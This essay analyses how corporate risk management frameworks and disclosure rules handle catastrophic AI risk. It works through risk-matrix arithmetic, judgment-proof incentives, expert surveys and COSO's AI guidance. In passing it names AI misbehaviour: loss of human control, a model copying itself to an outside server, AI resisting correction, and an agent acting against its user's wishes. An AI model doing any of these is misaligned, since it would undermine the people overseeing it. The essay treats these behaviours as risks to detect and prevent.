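# How Corporate Risk Frameworks Turn Catastrophic AI Risk into Adoption Advice

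## How companies manage and report risk

Large companies manage danger through enterprise risk management (ERM), the process of identifying, scoring and responding to whatever could affect the company's own objectives. They also disclose some of those dangers to outsiders in annual filings, sustainability reports and share prospectuses. Both practices developed around familiar hazards such as fraud, fire, lawsuits and bad debts. Companies have since extended them to climate change and are now extending them to artificial intelligence. Experts also fear AI harms far outside that range, such as a small chance of millions of deaths or of people permanently losing control of the technology. The question is whether tools built to protect a company can represent such a danger, or whether companies using them will omit it, reduce it to a harmless-sounding sentence, or turn it into advice to adopt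 AI faster.

### From objectives to the boardroom

Two bodies of guidance dominate ERM. One comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. The accounting firm PwC wrote the current version, COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), which sets out 20 principles under five headings. The other is ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, now in its second edition, *Risk management* (2018). Both are voluntary, and companies adapt them freely.

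Each framework follows much the same sequence. At a supermarket chain, for example, managers might set an objective of doubling online sales in three years. The board agrees a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Managers then identify what could get in the way, such as a cyberattack on the ordering system or a shortage of drivers. They score each risk, often on a risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood band and impact band. The matrix's arithmetic works poorly for rare, enormous harms. Managers then choose responses, such as buying backup servers, taking out insurance or accepting the risk. They record all this in a risk register, which lists each risk with its score, owner and response. Finally, they report the most serious entries to the board, which is supposed to challenge them, and revise the register as circumstances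 change.

Which risks a company lists depends on how it defines risk. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), a guide to environmental and social risks by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), gives COSO's definition of risk as the chance that "events will occur and affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives". ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In both definitions, the objectives belong to the organisation, and the effect can be good or bad. The cyberattack enters the supermarket's register because the supermarket would lose sales. Harm to others enters only if it would in turn affect the company, or if the company has made avoiding that harm one of its objectives.

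That last possibility is the best defence of the frameworks. COSO wants boards to check strategy against the company's mission and core values as well as its sales targets. COSO and WBCSD give the example of Unilever, which lists deforestation, water and women's rights among its issues because its stated purpose is to make "sustainable living commonplace". By the same logic, a company that adopted "contribute to no mass harm" as an objective would have to identify, score and respond to anything that threatened it. Both definitions can therefore cover an AI catastrophe, but only if it threatens something the company has chosen to pursue.

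In safety engineering, ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, regardless of whose objectives suffer. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the outline of their process from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for its content, because they think protecting human life comes first with the most advanced AI. They also leave out some responses that ISO 31000 permits, such as transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces the harm. Insurance, for example, reduces a supermarket's losses from a fire without making the people inside any safer.

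The ISO text may change. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage, and ISO's risk management committee has a separate working group on "societal risk management".

### What the board sees and what the public sees

Risk registers are private, so outsiders see only annual reports, securities filings and perhaps sustainability reports. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They call disclosure an imperfect proxy for what happens inside a company. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, to protect a competitive advantage, or disclose a risk that nobody is managing. What a company publishes or omits about a risk is therefore weak evidence of whether its board discussed it.

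COSO and WBCSD report that the issues in companies' sustainability reports do not always match the risks in their risk disclosures. WBCSD's members offered several explanations: staff struggle to put a money value on sustainability risks, especially distant and uncertain ones; risk managers and sustainability specialists seldom work together; and colleagues tend to regard whatever the specialists handle as less serious than an ordinary financial risk. All of these problems would apply to the risk of an AI catastrophe, which would be extremely hard to price.

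### Two kinds of materiality

Reporting rules use a test called materiality to decide whether a fact matters enough for a company to report. Under financial materiality, a company must report a fact that matters to its investors. Under impact materiality, it must report a fact that shows an important effect of the company on people or the environment. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards apply both tests, under general rules set out in *ESRS 1* (2026) by EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards. A company judges a financial risk by its likelihood and the size of its financial effect. It judges a harm to others by its severity, meaning how grave, widespread, and hard to undo it is. If the harm has not happened yet, the company also considers its likelihood.

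The two tests can give opposite results for the same event. One of the standard's own examples is a lender whose borrower breaches environmental standards and contaminates the land and water around its site. Suppose the loan is a small part of the bank's business, the borrower repays on time and nobody sues. The contamination is then financially immaterial, because the bank's investors face no loss. The bank still has to report it under impact materiality, because its loan helped finance contamination that is severe for the people who drink the water.

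Harm to others often becomes a financial matter later. COSO and WBCSD describe JBS, the world's largest meat company, which lost 31% of its equity value after allegations between 2015 and 2017 of corruption, contaminated meat, deforestation and slave labour. They attribute the most direct damage to weak governance and say environmental and social problems made it worse. Defenders of the investor's test can argue from cases like this that serious harm eventually affects a company's accounts. But that takes time and depends on customers, courts and investors still being around to react, which they might not be after a large enough catastrophe.

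Impact materiality looks more promising for rare disasters because EFRAG's text puts severity ahead of likelihood when a potential harm affects human rights. Mass death would seem to qualify. A company must also write its own disclosure where it has a material impact that no existing standard covers. However, it need only use information that it can get without undue cost or effort, and it should concentrate on areas where it thinks material impacts are likely to arise. A supermarket could fairly conclude that an AI catastrophe is not among them, though a company that builds the models would find that harder to argue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) makes the revised standards compulsory from financial year 2027, after an earlier directive reduced the number of companies that must use them.

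### Catastrophic AI risk and who faces it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, comparable harm to society, or permanent loss of human control. Researchers use slightly different thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to shape.

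*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how likely AI is to lead to catastrophic outcomes. The survey ran in late 2025 over three rounds, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their average estimates gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no new AI-specific measures. With practical, affordable measures in place, the average estimate for each of the 24 types was still above 5%.

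These figures are high, but the panel counted an event as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cause US$100 billion in losses, and a loss of that size would not by itself be catastrophic in the sense used above. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That outcome is much worse than the panel's threshold and the period is much longer, but 3% is still a very high probability for extinction.

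Nobody can check such estimates against a track record. ISO expects risk managers to use past and present information as well as expectations about the future, but for an AI catastrophe they have little besides the expectations. A risk manager who has to give a number is in much the same position as policymakers facing what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

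The right entry in that box depends on the company's role in AI. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, affects everyone's risk through what it trains, tests and releases. It also has the best evidence about what its models can do. For a developer, the question is whether its register and filings include the harm it might cause to other people, and whether such an entry could ever delay a release.

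An adopter uses models that others have built. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned stock. Both control how they deploy the model but not how the developer trained it. An adopter would contribute to a catastrophe only slightly and indirectly, by spending money on AI and giving AI systems access to its operations. Its managers have good reason to worry first about leaks, errors and bias in their own uses of AI. The question is whether anything in ERM prompts them to consider catastrophic risk as well, and what they could usefully do about it.

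A bystander company neither builds AI nor uses it much, but would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. It can do little beyond preparing for disruption and lobbying, so leaving catastrophic AI risk out of its risk register may be sensible. Bystanders are numerous. Saeri and colleagues quote US census figures from August 2026 in which 22% of all businesses, and 42% of those with 250 or more employees, used AI. But bystanders are rare among the largest companies. Of the 100 largest in the world, the same team classed 96 as deploying AI in their operations or products and 13 as developers of general-purpose models, with many companies holding more than one role.

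Saeri and colleagues' expert panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for acting. Under enterprise risk management (ERM), a company counts harm to its own objectives, so the companies with the most power to reduce the danger would count only a fraction of the damage.

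### Omission, empty mention and conversion

The test is whether a company's risk process and public reports can bring catastrophic AI risk to the attention of someone able to act on it, while keeping it recognisable as a danger to people. Nine cases from AI, climate and financial regulation bear on this. The process can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Companies may leave catastrophic AI risk out of their reports. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Forty-one acknowledged discrimination by AI, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, two acknowledged AI systems acting against human goals, and none acknowledged a race between developers at the expense of safety. Across the 24 risks, the team found no correlation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies mentioned it. The sample excluded several developers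 of the most capable models because their shares were not publicly listed.

A company may also mention a danger without changing anything it does. Its filing might warn that advanced AI could harm humanity but attach no owner, threshold, budget or decision to the warning. Such passages are often boilerplate, so general that they could appear unchanged in another company's report. Counting mentions will not reveal this problem. Saeri and colleagues counted any public recognition of a risk, whether or not the company described a response. They had also hoped to match responses to risks, but gave up because, although 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risk, few gave enough detail to show which risk it was for.

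The last possibility is that a company's risk process may turn a warning about catastrophic AI risk into advice to adopt AI. This happens when the company restates a danger to society as a threat to, or an opportunity for, itself. It might reason that AI could upend society and therefore its industry, that the risk it faces is therefore falling behind competitors, and that it should therefore adopt AI sooner. Each step is fairly natural if risk means an effect, good or bad, on the company's objectives. COSO lists a wider range of opportunities among the benefits of ERM, and the title of its later guidance on AI, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasizes opportunity.

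Framing catastrophic AI risk as a risk to the company can also make the public safer. A developer that fears ruinous lawsuits, for example, may hold back a dangerous model to protect itself. COSO and WBCSD recommend putting social and environmental issues in terms of company objectives because that brings them into the processes managers use to set priorities and allocate money. Guidance that urges companies to adopt AI without mentioning catastrophe leaves the danger out. That is weaker evidence than is needed to support the claim that corporate frameworks turn catastrophic risk into adoption advice, which requires cases where the danger was considered and then became a reason to adopt AI.

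## Scoring an AI catastrophe in a company risk register

A hypothetical company has US$10 billion of equity, the value left for shareholders after debts. It scores its risks on a five-by-five matrix. The likelihood bands, numbered 1 to 5, are under 1% a year, 1 to 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 50%, and over 50%. The impact bands are also numbered 1 to 5, and the top one covers any loss above $500 million. Managers multiply the two band numbers to get a score out of 25.

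Risk A is that the company adopts AI too late and loses business to faster rivals. Its managers estimate a 30% chance of this each year, at a cost of $600 million. Risk B is an AI catastrophe, with a 0.5% chance each year and a cost to society of $10 trillion. All of these numbers are made up.

| | Risk A: late AI adoption | Risk B: AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 30% (band 4) | 0.5% (band 1) |
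| Loss if it happens | $600 million (band 5) | $10 trillion (band 5) |
| Score | 20 | 5 |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $180 million | $50 million |
| Expected yearly loss to society | $180 million at most | $50 billion |

Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. The company cannot lose more than its $10 billion of equity, so its expected loss from B is 0.5% of that, or $50 million. Society's expected loss from A is probably well under $180 million, since rivals gain much of what the company loses. Its expected loss from B is $50 billion, which is then more than 280 times as large. Yet A scores four times as high as B, which ties with any nuisance that happens most years and costs almost nothing (5 x 1). A board that looked only at the top of the register would see a reason to adopt AI faster and might never discuss the catastrophe.

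The matrix is about right for shareholders. A's score is 4 times B's, and the company's expected loss from A is 3.6 times its expected loss from B. If the managers replaced the matrix with exact figures for the company's own losses, they would still put A first. They would put B first only if they counted losses that fall on other people.

### What the matrix hides

The matrix does make B harder to notice. A loss of $10 trillion is almost 17,000 times a loss of $600 million, but both fall in the top impact band. Oil companies have the same problem. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives the example of a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. That band holds both a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one, roughly what BP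 lost in the Macondo blowout.

Adding impact bands does not fix the ranking on its own, because the score multiplies the likelihood and impact band numbers. Suppose the company splits its top band into steps that each cover losses ten times larger than the last. B moves up to band 9 and scores 1 x 9 = 9, still less than half of A's 20. To beat A from the lowest likelihood band, B would have to reach band 21, which starts at $5 septillion, tens of billions of times the world's yearly output. When each band is ten times the size of the one before, the band numbers behave like logarithms, so multiplying the underlying quantities means adding their band numbers. Adding gives A 4 + 5 = 9 and B 1 + 9 = 10. This puts the two in the right order for society, but the margin is narrow and the method is only approximate, because the company's likelihood bands are not evenly spaced.

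The likelihood bands are also so coarse that a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "under 1%". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) called this range compression and calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that matrices can rank risks worse than chance would when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common.

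For example, suppose that a hazard's frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and that a two-by-two matrix counts anything above 0.5 as high. The matrix rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low risk because both values are low. Its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its actual risk is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a lower actual risk than every hazard rated low.

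In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) checked whether this happens with real hazards. They used Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where the worst diseases were the rarest. The low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and the team found Cox's reversals only after adding four artificial data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without driving them. That seems fair for blood infections, but an AI catastrophe is much more extreme in both likelihood and severity than anything in their data, so their reassurance may not apply to it.

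Some AI risk specialists want developers to use matrices anyway. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended matrices because they let a company compare catastrophic risks with its ordinary ones. They suggested adding a "global" impact band above "catastrophic" and giving impact more weight than likelihood. In their example, a global risk in the middle likelihood band still gets the highest priority. B's likelihood is two bands lower, so the company would have to extend the rule to the lowest band. That would be a quick change for a company that had decided to count harm to other people as impact.

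### Losses the company cannot pay

If the company is a victim of the catastrophe, nobody expects it to enter other victims' losses in its own register. But if the company causes the catastrophe, the $10 billion limit on its loss gives it less reason to be careful, because it cannot pay for harm beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts with someone who has $30,000 of assets. Being liable for a $100,000 accident is no worse for this person than being liable for a $30,000 one, since either way they lose everything. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

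In the model behind this, *x* is the cost of the care a company takes, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that care, *L* is the harm an accident would do, and *y* is the company's assets. Society does best when the company picks the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. If the company has to pay for any harm it causes, is indifferent to risk, and has assets smaller than the harm, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore counts only the fraction *y*/*L* of the harm that its care prevents. For B that fraction is $10 billion over $10 trillion, or one-thousandth. A precaution would have to prevent $1,000 of expected harm for every dollar it cost before it paid off for the shareholders.

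A company's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so care only lowers the chance of having to pay. A company that took proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to take care, and that some will take the right amount even though they could not pay for the whole harm.

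Shavell also considers remedies, none of them perfect. Compulsory insurance makes a company face the full expected cost of its activity, but it can make the company careless if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. If our company were the sole cause of B, a fair premium would be $50 billion a year, five times its equity, and it is hard to imagine an insurer that could pay a $10 trillion claim. By Shavell's reasoning, a company that cannot afford a fair premium for an activity probably should not engage in it. Direct safety regulation works regardless of how much money the company has, but the regulator must know which precautions to require.

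### One year or ten

If B has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. That moves it into likelihood band 2 and doubles its score to 10. The doubling reflects the band boundaries more than the danger, since B would also score 10 over three years, when its chance is only 1.5%, and would score 15 over eleven years, when its chance passes 5%.

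The longer period also raises A's score to the maximum of 25, because the chance that A happens at least once in ten years is 97%. B's score is now closer to A's but still much lower.

The two risks are much closer when measured in money. If the company can miss the move to AI only once, its expected loss from A over ten years is about $580 million, which can barely grow because the chance of A is already 97%. Its expected loss from B is about $490 million and still growing. A company that planned over decades would therefore have a selfish reason to take B seriously, even if it counted only its own equity, but one that scores risks against a three-year plan would not.

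### What an adopter and a developer can change

Managers use a register to decide what to do, and an adopter can do a great deal about A. Suppose it spends $50 million on AI systems and cuts the chance of A from 30% to 10%. Its expected loss falls by $120 million a year, and A's score drops from 20 to 15. Suppose instead that giving up AI altogether could lower the chance of B by one part in 100,000, which is probably an overestimate for a single customer. That would be worth $500,000 a year to society and $500 to the company. Neither figure would change the decision, given the $120 million saving from adoption. Thousands of adopters together might make a difference, but no company counts the others' contributions in its own register.

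The advice to adopt AI comes from A. B stays near the bottom of the register as a danger to society, probably with "monitor" in the response column. That is a defensible place for it for an adopter, and the adopter's managers have not misunderstood anything or restated the catastrophe as a business opportunity.

This scoring is much harder to defend for a frontier developer. Suppose the developer has the same equity and uses the same matrix, but the 0.5% is the chance that one of its own models causes the catastrophe. If three more months of testing before a release cost $200 million and lowered the chance to 0.4%, society's expected harm would fall by $10 billion, fifty times the cost. Shareholders would pay the $200 million, but their expected loss would fall by only $10 million. B would score 5 with or without the testing, so the register would not show the reduction in risk, but the delay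 would raise the score for falling behind competitors.

A negligence rule would help a little. If a court counted the extra testing as proper care, the testing would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $50 million, but that is still less than $200 million. Size would help more, because a developer worth over $200 billion would find the testing worthwhile for its shareholders alone, provided a catastrophe would cost them everything. This is a serious argument for relying on self-interest at the biggest companies, but it depends on someone tracing the harm to the developer and collecting the money, or on shareholders expecting the catastrophe to ruin the company anyway.

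Saeri and colleagues describe the same incentive in their survey of 272 experts. A developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. The experts rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most AI risks, but because of lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage rather than direct harm.

### Where a likelihood comes from

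A real company would need a better estimate than an invented 0.5%. It can use past losses to estimate the risk of fires and bad debts, but for an AI catastrophe it has to ask people. The most thorough recent attempt to do so is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which used the Delphi method of repeated anonymous rounds. The team recruited people from 37 countries with at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

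For each type of risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. They did this twice, once assuming no new measures against AI risk and once assuming practical ones. Without new measures, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between developers. With new measures, the average estimate fell to 12% for each of the first two risks and 7% for competition.

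If our company's managers copied these numbers into the register, B's score would depend on the period they chose. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if the danger is constant, so the same estimate gives B a score of 2 x 5 = 10 on a one-year view and 4 x 5 = 20 on a five-year view. The estimate also covers smaller losses than B. The panel counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and B is a hundred times that size. The managers could not add up the chances for the different risk types either, because one catastrophe could belong to several types, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen.

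The experts may also be too pessimistic. They were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the people who study a danger may be the most worried about it. The panel disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcome, which is the figure a risk manager would want.

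Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for events on the scale of 800 million deaths. Both sets of figures could be right because they describe different disasters. A risk manager can conclude from the survey only that people who study these dangers do not consider them negligible. Even so, Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines to point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many existing risk rules.

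When TechTarget, a trade publication for technology managers, covered the study, it quoted an executive at a recruitment software company who said that "governance is how you get more out of AI". She was talking about governance in general, so this is weak evidence that anyone turned the catastrophe into a sales pitch. But it does show how easily a warning about catastrophe can appear in the same article as advice on getting more out of AI.

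A risk manager is more likely to have seen the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which ranks 33 global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" comes 30th over two years and 5th over ten. Based on this report, a company could drop AI from its list of global concerns if it plans two years ahead, or put it near the top if it plans ten years ahead.

Both ranks are based on severity, not likelihood. The World Economic Forum asked business leaders, officials, academics and others in August and September 2025 to rate how severe each risk would be on a scale from 1 to 7, and then averaged the answers. It separately asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 4% of respondents chose AI, which placed it 8th. The AI category is also very broad and may cover much milder harms than a catastrophe. The Forum's explanation for the low two-year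 rank is that respondents saw AI's dangers as fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. If the second reason is right, some of the concern about AI is counted under those other risks.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this argument, a manager who leaves B out until somebody produces a better estimate has the burden of proof backwards, however reasonable that choice may seem when estimates are this uncertain. Hospital emergency rooms already follow the same principle, accepting many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argues that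 anyone who dismisses the doomsday needs to be extremely sure, and that the editors could not have been, but he does not claim that it is likely.

In the invented company's case, B's expected cost to society equals A's when the yearly chance of B is only 0.0018%, or about 1 in 56,000. The managers' 0.5% estimate could be 270 times too high and B would still be the bigger risk for society. To rank the two, the managers only need to be confident about whether the true chance is above or below 1 in 56,000, which is easier than estimating it precisely, but still not easy.

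Price would set a stricter standard for acceptable risk. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, his crude upper limit is the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, though it is unclear what in AI would correspond to a flight. His other example, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, is closer to a risk manager's situation. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. On our company's matrix, 1 in 100,000 and anything just under 1 in 100 fall in the same band, so the register could fail to show a disagreement of that size.

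The usual reply to Price is that tiny made-up probabilities can justify anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Somebody at the company's workshop could propose a Risk C, with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of destroying a future worth $1 sextillion. Its expected loss would be $1 trillion a year, twenty times that of B, and nobody could prove the numbers wrong. A colleague could then claim that faster AI adoption has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the same future. The same calculation that put catastrophe at the top of the register would then justify buying more AI.

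Price accepts that the worry is reasonable, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks the worry does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He adds that risk managers always work with rough and disputed estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving B off the register also amounts to an unstated guess about its probability.

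That answer has some merit, but it relies on surveys with the weaknesses described above. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* sets a stricter test. Before acting on a small chance of an enormous loss, people should be confident of a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the loss, and should have looked for other possibilities with an equal or greater expected loss. Risk C fails because nobody can give a lower limit for its probability. Risk B comes closer, because its loss is stated and several groups of experts put the chance of comparable disasters above zero. But an average of expert opinions is not a lower limit, so a sceptic could fairly say that B has not passed yet.

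Price's principle works best as a rule for deciding what to investigate, and is little help in deciding how much to spend. A company can follow it without settling on a probability, for instance by running a stress test, in which it assumes the event has happened and works out what would follow. Alternatively, as Koessler and Schuett suggest, it can replace the likelihood scale with a vulnerability scale, which rates how well the company's safeguards would prevent or contain the harm. An adopter would learn little about B from this, because other people control most of the safeguards that matter. But a developer could ask whether it would notice a model copying itself to an outside server, and whether it could shut the model down in time. Its engineers can test both, and the score would change if they fixed what they found.

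## COSO's guidance on AI for risk managers

COSO has twice published advice on applying its methods to AI. Three senior staff at the accounting firm Deloitte wrote the first paper, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which COSO commissioned and published in September 2021. According to its subtitle, the paper was meant to help companies "implement and scale" AI.

The paper is now mostly of historical interest. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and its examples include credit scoring and predicting when a conveyor belt will break. But it shows how experienced risk advisers applied COSO's categories to AI, and COSO's newer guidance builds on it.

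### What the 2021 paper counts as a risk

COSO's guidance, written by Deloitte authors, starts with the benefits of AI. It calls AI a "required business capability" and cites a forecast that spending on it would grow from $50 billion in 2020 to $110 billion in 2024. It then lists five kinds of risk: biased or unreliable results caused by poor data, models that nobody can explain, misuse of data, attacks on the models, and "societal stresses" from the rapid spread of AI.

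Only the last of these is mainly about society, and the guidance does not explain what the stresses might be. The consequences it lists next all fall on the company: damage to its reputation, lost shareholder value, fines and lawsuits. Elsewhere it mentions harm to other people, for example when a hospital fails to notice that a model is giving wrong diagnoses, but it does not cover harm on a much larger scale.

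The words "existential risk" appear in the paper as part of an organization's name. A table on regulatory compliance lists eight "example players" in AI policy, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Huw Price co-founded to study threats to human survival. The advice to businesses in the same table covers warning labels, rules for chatbots, and monitoring AI in the same way as human employees, but not existential risk.

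Just before that table, the paper advises companies to keep adopting AI. In a Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, 56% said they were slowing adoption because of its risks. The paper responds that companies may not be able to do this for long if they want to stay competitive, and suggests that "rather than tapping the brakes", they might do better to manage the risks.

This advice to carry on adopting AI responds to a warning that was not about catastrophe, so it only resembles the conversion described earlier. The guidance includes a chart of Deloitte's survey results that shows eleven concerns, starting with cybersecurity, which worried 62% of respondents a great deal. The others include AI failures that disrupt the business, legal liability, job losses and a backlash from customers. Better management is a reasonable answer to most of these. A bank that worries about leaking customer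 data can encrypt the data and continue with its project. The guidance also calls for risk assessments to inform "go/no-go decisions", so it allows for a company abandoning a particular use of AI.

Still, COSO's guidance strongly favors going ahead with AI. One reason it gives for identifying AI risks is to find opportunities for "higher adoption of AI". It also argues that good ERM can govern AI because AI is like a company's other technology. People who fear losing control of AI would dispute that comparison, because they worry that AI could resist attempts to correct it, which is not a concern with a payroll system.

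### Five responses to a risk

COSO's paper gives managers five ways to respond once they have identified and scored a risk. These responses work well for the risks of a particular AI system. An adopter might instead be worried about a catastrophe caused by a model it neither built nor uses.

| Response | Meaning | Use against a catastrophe the company does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Do nothing, because the risk is within the company's appetite or the board approves it | Available, and probably what most adopters do without discussing it |
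| Avoid | Stop using a model, or use it for less | Ends the company's own small contribution, while everyone else carries on |
| Pursue | Take more risk for better performance, for instance by using AI more widely | Available, and adds almost nothing to the danger |
| Reduce | Use tests and controls to make the risk less severe | Limits what the company's own AI systems can damage |
| Share | Pass on part of the risk, for instance by outsourcing work to specialists | Little use if the specialist or insurer is a victim too |

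The company's choice of response barely changes the chance of the catastrophe, so managers will choose among the five on ordinary business grounds, and "pursue" is the one that promises better performance. A register that scores late adoption far above catastrophe, like the one in the previous section, would also push them toward "pursue".

COSO's rule for accepting risks could lead a board to discuss an AI catastrophe, even if the board then did nothing about it. Managers generally need the board's approval to accept a risk beyond the company's appetite. Hardly any board would say that mass death was within its appetite, so a company that applied the rule literally would have to put the catastrophe on the board's agenda. But somebody must first enter the catastrophe in the risk register, and nothing in the paper prompts them to do so.

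The list also lacks a response aimed at the people who do control the danger. A company could question its AI suppliers about their safety testing, support regulation, or pay for research. The guidance's examples of ways to "reduce" a risk are controls inside the company, such as testing and auditing models, though the heading could be read generously to cover these other responses too.

Near the end of the paper, a chart sorts risks by how far a company can control them and whether it can expect a reward for taking them. Catastrophes and regulatory changes are "imposed risks", which come from outside and bring no reward. Adopting new technology is a "calculated risk", which a company takes on purpose to create value. The paper does not specify what kind of catastrophe belongs in the first group, and the authors may well have had earthquakes in mind. But a company adopting AI would naturally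 use this chart to class an AI catastrophe as an imposed risk and its own use of AI as a calculated one, with nothing in the chart to connect the two.

That is close to the truth for most adopters, but it would be badly wrong for a frontier developer, because releasing a model could both bring the reward and cause the catastrophe.

### The 2026 guidance on generative AI

The newer guidance, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), covers AI that produces text, images and code, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Three accounting professors wrote it with a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta, which builds its own AI models. The guidance applies COSO's framework for internal control, which is narrower than ERM and covers the checks that keep a company's operations, reports and legal compliance reliable.

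COSO's guidance sorts uses of generative AI into eight types, such as extracting data from documents, processing transactions and making forecasts. For each type, it suggests likely risks, controls and measurements. The risks include invented facts, bias, leaks, malicious prompts, fraud with deepfakes, and suppliers that change a model without warning. In one of the three longer cases, an AI tool misses termination clauses in scanned contracts. In another, an AI tool fails to record an expense after a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills. In the third, a writing assistant puts confidential product plans into draft emails to customers.

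A company following this guidance sets an objective for each use of AI, then looks for anything that could prevent it from meeting that objective. The guidance treats harm to outsiders mostly as a legal or reputational problem, although it also tells companies, in an overview chart, to assess their social and environmental impacts. It does not discuss mass harm or loss of human control.

COSO's newer guidance promotes AI adoption less strongly than its earlier guidance did. It tells managers to check whether they need generative AI at all, because simpler software is sometimes more reliable. It closes by urging companies to put controls in place quickly, so that they can benefit from AI sooner without the downsides of "uncontrolled adoption". It doesn't present any danger to society as a reason to adopt AI.

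Some of the controls would also help a little against more serious failures. COSO wants each AI tool to have a named owner, and it wants companies to restrict who can change a tool's settings, keep logs, and be ready to restore an earlier version. If an agent started acting against its user's wishes, it could do less damage at a company that did all this.

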